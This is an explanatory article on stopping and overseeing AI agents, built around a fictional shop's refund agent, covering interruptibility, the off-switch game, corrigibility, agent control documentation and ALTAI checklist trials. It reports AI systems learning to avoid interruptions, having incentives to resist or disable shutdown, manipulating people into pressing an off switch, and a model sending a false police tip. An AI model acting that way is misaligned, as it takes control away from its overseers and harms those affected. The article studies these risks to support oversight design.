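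The simplest limit on updates is to let only a copy of the agent learn. The live agent stays fixed during the week, and on Monday the shop replaces it with the copy if the copy passes a test on old claims with known answers. The test should include types of claims that the agent already handled well, because an agent that has just learned about electronics may get worse at shoes. In ALTAI's glossary, the High-Level Expert Group on AI warns that a system that learns continually is prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training interferes with what it learned before.

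The test also has to include enough claims to show whether an update makes the system worse. Suppose the current version wrongly pays 2% of the claims it should refuse, and the update raises this to 5%. On 100 such claims, the shop would expect two mistakes from the current version and five from the updated one, a difference that could easily be chance. On 1,000 claims, it would expect 20 and 50, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

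After the test, the new version could handle 5% of claims for a week, or 100 a day. Clerks would need about 3.3 hours a day to check them all. If the old version makes one wrong payment per 100 claims and the new one makes three, the clerks would expect to find about 21 errors that week instead of seven.

Some changes call for a new assessment as well as a test. Under technical robustness, ALTAI includes a question about whether the team has a way to tell when a system has changed enough to merit a new review. The shop could answer it with a list of triggers:

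- the supplier changes the model, or the agent gains a tool or permission;
- the share of test claims that the agent approves moves more than two percentage points from the last approved version;
- the shop starts selling in another country or adds a new type of product;
- the shop has had to restore an earlier version.

Another ALTAI question is whether a system's own operation can invalidate the data or assumptions behind its training. For example, if customers discover that the refund agent rarely questions claims for headphones, more people will make false ones, and last year's headphone claims will no longer be a good guide to this year's. The shop should therefore update its test claims regularly, but keep one set unchanged for comparing versions of the agent.

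*Rollback* means restoring an earlier version. It works only if the shop still has a version from before the fault. Suppose a bad lesson enters the agent's notes on 3 March and a clerk discovers it on 24 March. If the shop keeps copies for 14 days, every remaining copy contains the lesson. The shop should keep copies for longer than a fault could plausibly go unnoticed. Storage is cheap, so a year is reasonable.

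Rollback also doesn't undo past decisions. The agent handled 42,000 claims in those three weeks, and the shop can no longer cancel the payments. It has to review at least a sample of the claims and keep the misleading ratings out of the next round of learning, or the agent will learn the same behavior again.

Frequent updates make the stop mechanism harder to trust too. Guidance from the University of York describes the automatic off switch as a classical engineering method that becomes more complicated when a system can adapt in operation. The shop runs a stop drill every night, but if the agent changes every week and the count of successful drills restarts each time, the count never exceeds seven. Seven successes out of seven are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of 35%. The shop can avoid this by keeping the stop in the payment service, which the agent's learning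 can't alter. Then it needs to restart the count only when the tools, permissions or payment service change.

### When an interruption becomes part of the lesson

Stopping a learning system can change what it learns in ways that nobody intended. This can happen in *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours those that earn more.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important and only wanted to keep it dry.

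In their 2016 paper, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. During an interruption the agent follows an interruption policy, such as standing still, instead of its own:

probability of an action = *θI* × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − *θI*) × (its probability under the agent's own policy).

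Here *I* is between 0 and 1 and specifies when an interruption should occur. The factor *θ* starts below 1 because an agent that is always interrupted in a situation can't learn what happens there. It then rises towards 1, so the agent eventually obeys almost always.

A learning agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. It still stops when someone interrupts it, but it doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

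Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate a value, *Q*, for each action in each situation. After every step, both update the estimate in the same way:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (reward + *γ* × value of the next action).

The learning rate *α* determines how much one experience changes the estimate, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning and Sarsa differ only in which next action they use in the update. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so if an operator forces the agent to stand still, the low value of standing still enters the estimate.

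Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence with two situations. In situation 1, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay there, or earn 1 and move to situation 2. There it can earn 1 again, but an operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.5, earning 1 at every step is worth 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), while staying in situation 1 is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time in situation 2, the route through it is worth less than 1.75, so staying in situation 1 is worth more.

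Sarsa therefore learns to stay in situation 1, where nobody interrupts. Q-learning still assigns the other route a value of 2 and keeps taking it. A small change fixes Sarsa. When an operator interrupts, the calculation uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version is safely interruptible if the agent keeps exploring every action and certain other conditions hold.

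Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't reliably predict whether it ignores interruptions. Q-learning ignores them, which is usually explained by its being *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about the best behaviour while following another. But one form of Sarsa ignores them too, even though it is *on-policy* and learns the value of the behaviour it follows. They also find that methods which simply search for the policy with the highest total reward adapt to interruptions and can come to favour situations with less oversight. Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback, because a robot that learns as if its commands always took effect won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

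These results don't automatically apply to agents built on language models. Developers often train such models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, these methods are not safely interruptible by default, but a simple modification sometimes makes them so. When several agents learn together, interrupting one can also change what the whole group learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to that case.

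If the shop's supplier retrains the refund agent on its logs, the shop should ask how the training treats claims that a clerk halted. Counting each halt as a failed claim could teach the agent to favour claims that clerks seldom halt. Deleting the halted claims can also bias the agent, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. If clerks mostly halt large claims, the agent would have few large claims left to learn from. It is better to record the right decision for each halted claim and train on that.

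A planned halt needs different treatment because the agent should take it into account. If the shop stops the agent at two every morning for maintenance, the agent should avoid leaving a payment half finished. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem that may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

In tests, some AI models have resisted being shut down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system could do this without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve its goal while it is off. For example, an agent that maximises the number of claims it closes would have a reason to resist shutdown.

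*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, presents a simple model of the problem. An agent wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent believes an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −30 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 on average. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 30 = 1.5. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for an agent that is 95%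 sure the action is good.

| Agent's choice | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −6 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless human | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a human who errs a quarter of the time | 1.5 | 6.75 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage over the next best choice is the expected benefit if the action is good or the expected harm if it is bad, whichever is smaller. For the unsure agent, these are 6 and 12, so deferring gains 6. For the confident agent, they are 9.5 and 1.5, so deferring gains only 1.5. In this model, the agent's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty, so the incentive weakens as the agent becomes more confident.

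An agent's incentive to defer to a human can disappear when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human errs a quarter of the time. An agent that is 95% sure its action is good expects a payoff of 8 from acting and 6.75 from deferring, so it acts. In this example, deferring is the best choice only while the agent is between 50% and 90% sure. For deferring to be the best choice at 95%, the human would have to err less than about 14% of the time.

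Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't always defer to a human. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. But the argument depends on the agent's confidence being justified. An overconfident agent doesn't wait for correction, even though it needs it most. If it is 95% sure when the true probability is 60%, it acts and loses 6 on average, although deferring would have gained 1.5.

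Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes the agent less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that waiting for the human has no downside. If the human's time reduced the payoff by 2 units per question, the confident agent would expect 7.5 from deferring, even to a faultless human, and would act instead.

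A deeper objection is that the agent may stop being uncertain about what the human wants. In the model, it can learn this only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. Critics describe a related difficulty, the *problem of fully updated deference*. Once an agent has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no further reason within the model to let them overrule it.

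Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make the generous assumptions that human errors become rarer as the stakes rise and that the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the agent's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players who see only part of the situation, as the refund clerk does when the screen shows a false return record.

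Today's agents don't normally make an explicit calculation of this kind, so nobody can use the game to predict whether a particular agent will defer. The game is most useful as a warning to designers that a shop shouldn't let the agent decide whether the clerk is competent enough to stop it.

### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. An agent with a shutdown button should shut down safely when someone presses it, but have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. The same must hold for any new subsystem the agent creates and any modified version of itself.

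One proposal, *utility indifference*, is to give the agent a bonus for being switched off that offsets what it would lose. Suppose it expects a utility of 10 if it keeps working and 2 if it shuts down. A bonus of 8 for shutting down makes the two outcomes equal. With a bonus of 5, the agent would still gain by preventing a shutdown, and with a bonus of 12 it would gain by causing one.

The bonus is hard to set because it has to change with the agent's prospects. According to *Utility indifference*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, researchers now believe that one version of the formula is flawed. That version calculates the bonus as the best expected result without a button press minus the best expected result after one. The minus sign is suspicious because it makes the bonus grow as the prospects after shutdown get worse.

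Making an agent completely indifferent to being switched off may not be enough, because the agent then has no reason to keep the off button working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that such an agent treats a person's decision to stop it much like a lightning strike, as an event that contains no information about whether it was doing something wrong.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. If the system gained access to its own off button, it would press it, so the shutdown would reveal any dangerous new ability. Soares and colleagues had already objected that such an agent would have an incentive to manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it sounds. It could still be a nuisance for the refund shop, since the quickest way for the system to get a clerk to press the button is to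 make a bad payment.

None of these proposals is a component that a team can buy and install. ALTAI also has no question about whether a system has an incentive to avoid being stopped. A team with an advanced agent could add this question, and a sensible answer would cover how the supplier tested for such behaviour and which parts of the stop mechanism work without the agent's cooperation.

### What developers document about their agents

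A shop that buys an agent depends on the controls its supplier provides. The broadest survey is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents, including chat assistants, web-browsing agents and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. It is based on public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers.

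| Control | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
| No documented stop, although the agent runs autonomously | 4 |
| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning without a detailed record | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |
| "Watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| Isolated environment that contains the agent | 9 |
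| No documented guardrails | 9 |

The figures cover only what is documented, and Staufer and colleagues didn't test whether any stop functions work. An undocumented stop function may still exist, but a buyer can't plan to use one that the supplier doesn't describe. Only four developers gave substantive comments on their entries, and products may have changed since.

A documented stop may also halt more than the user intends. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If the shop ran its refunds and stock orders on such a platform, halting one would halt the other, so a clerk might hesitate to use the stop. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to intervene once a task had started.

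Business platforms can also make it hard to see how independent the finished agent is. People set up its triggers and rules by hand, but afterwards a new e-mail or a database change can start it with nobody present. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. The refund shop should check its own agent's settings and whether an incoming complaint can restart the agent after a halt.

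Suppliers publish even less about safety tests. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the 30 agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, but only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute, because an agent's memory, tools and planning also affect what it does.

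### Permissions, spending limits and identities

Nobody can foresee everything an autonomous agent might do, so it makes sense to restrict what it can do. Singapore's framework for agents starts from the same idea. Staufer and colleagues found that eight consumer-facing agents limit their tools' permissions and range of actions, while platforms for building agents generally leave such limits to the customer. The shop would therefore have to set most of them itself.

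| Measure | For the refund agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | It can read orders and warehouse scans, and pay only into the account the customer paid from. | It pays a false claim into the right account. |
| Spending limits | It can pay up to €100 per claim without approval, and €3,000 an hour in total. | Wrong refunds replace correct ones and the total looks normal. |
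| Separate identity | Each copy has its own account and key. | The agent does harm before anyone revokes the key. |
| Expiring access | The key stops working after each shift unless the overseer renews it. | The overseer renews it out of habit. |

Permissions work best as a list of what the agent may do, with everything else blocked. Such a list would have kept Anthropic's model from sending its false tip to the police, unless someone had deliberately added the tip form to the list. The refund agent doesn't need to edit orders, delete its logs or raise its own limits.

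The period of a spending limit matters as much as its size. With the €100 approval threshold, the agent pays about €50,000 a day automatically, or €2,083 an hour. If a fault makes it send €100 every second, it can spend an unused daily limit of €60,000 in ten minutes, while an unused hourly limit of €3,000 stops it after 30 seconds. At night, when nobody is there to cancel the payments, the hourly limit reduces the immediate loss from €60,000 to €3,000. Reaching the limit should halt the agent until a person has checked it, so that it does not start again when the next hour begins.

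A separate identity keeps the agent from acting under a clerk's name. The shop can then tell from the logs who made each payment, and can revoke the agent's access without locking the clerk out. Giving each copy of the agent its own key also lets the overseer stop one copy and leave the others running.

Organisations outside the shop also need to recognise the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that, of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically so that a website could verify where they came from. Six identified themselves in ways that resembled an ordinary person's browser. If such an agent misbehaves on another company's website, that company may not know whom to contact, and the agent's overseer may never hear about the fault.

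## How do teams use the lists, and what have trials found?

The few published trials suggest that ALTAI helps people discuss a system's weaknesses, but its scores depend heavily on who gives the answers. The trials contain little about stopping a system. One team answered that it had no way to abort a decision, another found the advice on stop buttons hard to apply, and a third left the question out of its survey.

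### The intended process

The 2019 Guidelines include a table that divides the work among an organisation's departments. The right-hand column applies it to the refund agent.

| Department | Job in the Guidelines | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Product development | Assess the system with the list and log the results | The engineer and the clerks answer the questions |
| Quality assurance | Check the results and escalate unsatisfactory ones | Someone outside the team tries the stop button |
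| Management and board | Discuss the system and decide on critical concerns | The head of customer service and the finance manager decide whether the agent may pay at night |
| Legal and compliance | Monitor the use of the list and keep it up to date | The lawyer adds questions when the agent gains a new power |
| Human resources | Ensure a mix of skills and suitable training | A clerk who has handled false claims joins the developers |
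| Procurement | Include a check for trustworthy AI in purchases | The buyer gets the supplier's answers before signing |

The Guidelines recommend logging the results in both technical and management terms. The shop's engineer might write that a halt doesn't clear the retry queue, and should add to the entry, for the board, that some refunds could still go out at midnight after someone stops the agent. The team should also repeat the assessment when the system changes.

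ALTAI's web tool colour-codes its text, according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*. The organisation describes its system by answering questions on a white background, its answers to blue questions feed into recommendations, and it rates its own compliance where the text is red. The tool then produces the recommendations and a chart of how well the system meets the seven requirements. If the shop rates its oversight highly, the chart will look good even if nobody watches the payments at night.

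### Four assessments of one system

The best test of those charts is a Norwegian study presented in August 2026, *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, by Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud. It examined a platform where people sell used goods to each other. The company that runs it had bought an AI component that recommends products. Three researchers, with expertise in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, each completed the web tool separately. Two senior employees of the company completed it together.

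The four charts differed widely. One researcher gave the component zero for transparency, the other two gave it about 3, and the company gave itself about 4. The company also gave itself only about 1 to 1.5 on five of the seven requirements, including human agency and oversight, so it wasn't simply rating itself generously. The charts came closest to agreeing on technical robustness and safety, where the scores were low.

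Part of the trouble was missing information. The researchers had no documentation of the model, its training data or its tests, and the company couldn't answer several questions either, because it had bought the component ready-made. The tool has no "don't know" option, so the researchers had to guess. Tokas and colleagues chose not to ask the supplier for its documents because they wanted to reproduce an ordinary buyer's position. They therefore can't separate the effect of missing information from that of vague questions or different values. Even so, a buyer comparing two suppliers' charts can't tell whether differences come from the products or the assessors.

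The company found the exercise "very little useful" for evaluating the recommender, although it praised the list's thoroughness. It thought many questions were meant for firms that develop their own AI. The researchers were more positive, because the process had helped them discuss the system and find concerns. But the company is closer to ALTAI's intended user, so its opinion should probably count for more in judging whether a business would repeat the exercise.

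Tokas and colleagues advise teams to treat ALTAI as a guide for discussion and to document their disagreements. The refund shop could ask its engineer, night clerk and finance manager to answer the oversight questions separately. If the engineer writes that there is a stop procedure and the night clerk writes that there isn't, the shop has found a disagreement that an agreed "yes" would have hidden.

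### What teams answered about stopping and detection

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied the list to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car for pedestrians. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit in under four seconds, a neural network checks a camera image for pedestrians. If it finds one, the car brakes. A "safety cage" rejects images that differ too much from the network's training data.

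Two students drafted the answers, two researchers revised them, and four people from an engineering firm checked them from an industrial perspective. They answered on behalf of an invented supplier and covered planned versions of SMIRK as well as the prototype. The study is therefore better evidence of whether the questions fit such a system than of what a real supplier does.

Most questions fit, but the team set aside those about direct contact with users, such as accessibility and unhealthy attachment to the system, because the car maker designs what the driver sees and hears. It also set aside the whole section on society and the environment as too broad for a supplier of one component.

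On oversight, the team classed SMIRK as human-on-the-loop and acknowledged that there was no procedure for aborting the system's momentary decisions. This is reasonable, since nobody could review a decision that has to take effect within four seconds. Borg and colleagues concluded that training the developers in oversight was therefore crucial. Such training may improve the next version, but it doesn't help a driver whose car has just braked unnecessarily. The safety cage is a better substitute for a stop button than training is, because it acts before the car brakes.

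When the cage rejects an image, SMIRK asks the driver to take over. The driver then has less than four seconds, which may be enough for someone who is already driving but would be useless to a sleeping passenger in a driverless taxi. The teams behind both systems could report a handover to a person as their fallback plan, so a team that gives this answer should add how long the handover takes and what the person is doing beforehand.

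The answer on detection depended on the version. The first two versions have no network connection and no means of finding unintended behaviour. The third sends camera images, radar data and decisions to the supplier, whose engineers can study odd cases afterwards. The fourth also retrains its neural network in the car every night. A single "yes" for the whole product would be wrong for the first two versions, so the answer needs to specify the version.

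Borg and colleagues considered needless braking the main hazard, because another car may run into the one that brakes, but it is harder to detect than a missed pedestrian. The later versions can find missed pedestrians by comparing SMIRK's decisions with the driver's braking or with collisions. To learn about needless braking, they need the driver to report it, for example by pressing a button. The refund shop has even more trouble detecting overpayments, since overpaid customers seldom complain.

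In the Norwegian study, the web tool recommended a stop button or a procedure to safely abort an operation. Tokas and colleagues thought this made sense for autonomous systems but was difficult to interpret for an online shopping platform. The wording may have been more of a problem than the idea. If the platform's recommender began to promote recalled child seats, the company would want to switch it off and show the newest listings instead. An easier question to answer would have been "Can you turn the recommendations off, and what will customers see then?"

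Stahl and Leach (2022), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, used ALTAI on a much larger scale in the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with more than 100 partners and over €400 million in EU funding. A 2021 ethics review required the project to explain, among other things, how people would keep meaningful control over important decisions. Stahl and Leach turned ALTAI into an online survey and analysed 115 responses. Forty respondents used or developed AI, and 14 had a system that could significantly affect people or society.

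Of those 14 systems, two were self-learning or autonomous, six had a human in the loop, three had a human on the loop and three had a human in command. Only four respondents thought their system could affect human agency or autonomy, and the survey asked only those four to explain their oversight measures. Any team can avoid this weakness in the survey's design by asking about oversight before asking whether the system could affect agency or autonomy.

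The survey had no question about stopping, but one respondent raised shutdown when asked about reliability, describing a robot arm that might move out of bounds and promising future safeguards to shut it down. Other answers left responsibility to the people using the system. One respondent wrote that clinicians would review the results and make the final decision, and another pointed to the agreement that users sign to get access. Neither answer shows that the clinicians or users could recognise a wrong result.

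Stahl and Leach acknowledge that they changed some of ALTAI's questions and surveyed individuals, although the list is meant for mixed teams. They expect other research projects to do the same, because it is tempting to send out a list of questions as a form.

A study from education shows why a person's power to overrule a system isn't enough. Fedele, Punzi and Tramacere (2024), in *The ALTAI checklist as a tool to assess ethical and legal implications*, assessed a tool they had built to predict which pupils are likely to fail. The teacher can ask for a prediction alone, a prediction with its probability, or both with an explanation. In one example, the tool gave a pupil an 89% chance of failing, and the explanation showed that one of the tool's models had given a little weight to the pupil's sex and age. A teacher who asked only for the prediction could still overrule it, but would not know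 about this reason to do so.

Under ALTAI's definitions, all three settings could count as human-in-the-loop. Fedele and colleagues argue that none of the list's questions can be answered adequately with just a yes or no, and that the list helps reveal commonly overlooked weaknesses during design. They assessed their own proof of concept, trained on public data from two Portuguese schools, so the study can't show how teachers would use the tool.

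### From issues to measures

Once a team finds a weakness, it has to choose a remedy. Prégent and Grinbaum created a training course for this step, which they describe in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026). The course combines a short checklist based on ALTAI with a portfolio of 119 measures that academic, policy and industry partners helped develop. They tried it in eleven sessions between April and October 2026.

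| Audience | Sessions | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 4 | 298 |
| Members of research ethics committees | 3 | 62 |
| EU ethics appraisal experts | 2 | 39 |
| Policymakers | 1 | 18 |
| AI researchers and engineers | 1 | 15 |

A session lasts three hours. After half an hour of theory, small groups spend 90 minutes on a realistic case. They use the checklist to pick out the most serious issues, assign each to one of ALTAI's seven requirements, and choose up to eight measures from the portfolio. If time remains, they look for conflicts between requirements, such as an audit log that helps accountability but harms privacy. The groups then compare their choices.

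Participants readily raised ethical questions but struggled to turn them into practical measures. Prégent and Grinbaum therefore had them explicitly assign each issue to a requirement before choosing measures. They also limited the number of measures because ethics reviewers sometimes chose dozens. Engineers tended to focus too narrowly on one technical problem. The difficulty of moving from issues to measures may stem partly from ALTAI itself. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025), which proposes another assessment method, cites a review that found that ALTAI offered too few recommendations that industry could act on.

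The subjects people turned to first also varied by profession. Lawyers quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, many engineers began with robustness and safety, and policymakers and civil society representatives often started with discrimination and well-being. None of these groups typically started with human oversight. A mixed team might therefore cover many subjects and still leave stop mechanisms until the end, so it would be sensible to make one member responsible for the oversight questions from the start.

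These findings come from informal observation and feedback. Prégent and Grinbaum didn't measure what participants learned and had no comparison group working without the checklist. More than two-thirds of the 432 participants were students, 250 of them in one session, and only one session was for people who already build AI systems. The trials show where people get stuck, but not whether the course leads to safer systems.

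### Oversight measures in the portfolio

The course's checklist has three questions on human oversight. They ask whether people supervise the system and how, whether they can intervene or override its outputs, and whether it tells users about uncertain or unexpected results. The question about a stop button is gone. The portfolio partly makes up for this, as these examples for the refund agent show:

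| Measure, in brief | At the shop |
|---|---|
| People make the high-risk or sensitive decisions | A clerk approves refunds above €100 |
| People can pause, override or reverse automated decisions | The overseer can halt payments and cancel those from the past 30 minutes |
| AI helps with oversight when people reach their limits, and someone tests how well it does | A monitor flags suspicious payments, and the shop plants false claims to test it |
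| Set thresholds trigger an automatic response, a call to a person or an interruption | Three missing warehouse scans alert the clerk, and five halt payments |
| The system stays within its mandate | The agent pays only into the account the customer paid from |
| A named role watches for signs of harm and responds | The rota shows who is on duty |
| Responsibilities have no gaps during handovers or updates | A deputy takes over before the clerk goes to lunch |

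Several of these measures are more specific than ALTAI's questions, and one brings back the pilot list's thresholds. None of the measures in the table sets a time limit or requires anyone to test the stop, so the shop would have to add both requirements.

One of the exercises shows why time matters. A fictional driverless taxi enters a construction zone with an outdated map and drives 500 metres in the lane for oncoming traffic. Other drivers sound their horns, but the car doesn't call for help. The passengers contact support, which responds after two minutes. The remote operator then needs ten seconds to move the car back.

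The override worked, but no one used it for two minutes, and that delay was the problem. For oversight, the trainer's guide suggests built-in control features, the power to override or reverse decisions, and clear responsibilities. It leaves out the threshold measure, which fits this case best because it could make the car call the operator or stop by itself. The suggestions are only examples, but a group that followed them closely could design a taxi with excellent controls without shortening the delay.

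### A 15-question version

*An abbreviated assessment list* (Dignum, Nieves and colleagues, 2021), from Umeå University in Sweden, reduces ALTAI to 15 questions. It is meant mainly for AI applications shared through a European online catalogue, but also for organisations that want a quick scan of a system they plan to build or buy. Each answer earns two points if the organisation has dealt with the matter and can provide evidence, one if it has done so partly, and none if it hasn't.

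One question covers how easily users can deactivate or remove the system once they no longer want or need it. Dignum and colleagues drew on their experience with Covid-19 tracing apps, where a person should be able to delete the app and its data. Clear instructions for removal earn full marks, even if the system has no fast stop mechanism. For example, a shop could write such instructions for its refund agent and still take an hour to halt the payments.

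Two other questions are more useful to the refund shop's customers. One is whether people can get a service without using the AI system, though this question applies to public services. The other is whether users can contest a decision or demand that a person intervene. A customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused would benefit from both. Neither helps with overpayments, and the list has no question about who watches the system or how anyone would notice a fault. Dignum and colleagues don't intend the list to replace the full assessment, and it clearly can't do so for an agent that spends money.

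### How many organisations use the lists?

Very little is known about how teams use the lists. Tokas and colleagues call ALTAI widely used, but none of the studies described here, including theirs, give a number of users. Turnout for the 2019 trial doesn't show how many organisations use the list, because those that took part may not have continued using it.

The web tool keeps its results confidential, so outsiders learn that an organisation has used it only if the organisation says so. In 2022, Stahl and Leach found no mechanism for collecting experience with ALTAI, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a catalogue of AI tools that could serve that purpose, since it invites users to submit their cases, but its entry for ALTAI lists none. Companies may well use the list privately, but outsiders can't learn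 from what they found.

The clearest sign of regular use is in research funding. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, includes ALTAI in its guidance on ethics self-assessment. According to Stahl and Leach, the programme "strongly encouraged" applicants who use or develop AI to work with the list. They expected such requests to become normal for AI projects. That would bring ALTAI to many research teams, though often before they have built the system, when they can only answer questions about overseers and stop buttons by describing what they plan to do.

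Evidence from purchasing and company management is thinner. On the web tool's front page, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI presents the list as suitable for systems that an organisation buys as well as those it develops. The company in the Norwegian study assessed its recommender after buying it, when it had less power to demand answers from the supplier. Borg and colleagues predicted in 2021 that car makers would come to require such assessments from their suppliers, but none of the later studies described here documents a contract that depended on one. The refund shop can still ask its supplier to demonstrate a halt before the contract is signed, and count the payments that go out anyway.

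## Do checklists make systems safer?

Checklists probably help people notice gaps in an AI system, but there is little evidence that they change what teams build, and apparently none that they reduce harm. For example, a question about the stop button might lead an engineer at a shop to notice that the refund agent's retry timer keeps running after a halt. The shop would then have to take time from other work to fix the timer. The fix would reduce harm only if someone later halted the agent during a real fault and fewer customers got two refunds as a result.

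Checklists have the most support as a way to notice gaps. Several teams that tried ALTAI found weaknesses worth discussing. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (Aucouturier and Grinbaum, 2025) offers a two-page checklist for AI in healthcare, with similar results. In its training sessions, an hour is usually enough to list five to ten questions relevant to a project. But nobody in these trials compared using a checklist with an hour of discussion without one, which might have worked as well.

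Researchers have rarely studied whether responsible AI tools, such as checklists, change what people build. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications and found that most evaluations assessed whether a tool was easy to use. Evidence on whether checklists reduce harm comes from outside AI, and the best-measured case is surgery.

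### What happened in surgery

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, that someone has given antibiotics in time, and that no sponge is missing.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States, introduced the checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after in 101 of those hospitals.

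| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The falls in deaths and complications were statistically significant in the eight hospitals but not in Ontario. The two studies counted complications differently, so the changes in their complication rates are more comparable than the rates themselves. A small sample doesn't explain Ontario's result, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That range is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

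One explanation is that Ontario's staff often didn't actually use the checklist, as the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an editorial published with the study. Hospitals reported using it in almost every operation, but staff can tick a form without doing the checks. In Haynes and colleagues' study, each hospital had, besides the checklist, a local leader, the support of its administrators and a full-time data collector. The researchers also told the local leaders which weaknesses they had found, and visited every site. Urbach and colleagues accept that more team training or better monitoring might have produced a larger effect.

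The earlier study may also have overestimated the benefit. People tend to work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the results, but the staff presumably knew about the study even when nobody was watching. The fall in mortality is also based on fewer than 100 deaths in total.

Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. Among the eight hospitals, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the lower-income ones and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the high-income ones, where the drop could be chance. This can't be the full explanation, because complications fell clearly in the high-income hospitals as well. The argument that three months was too short for Ontario to see a benefit is also unconvincing, because Haynes and colleagues began counting in the first week of use.

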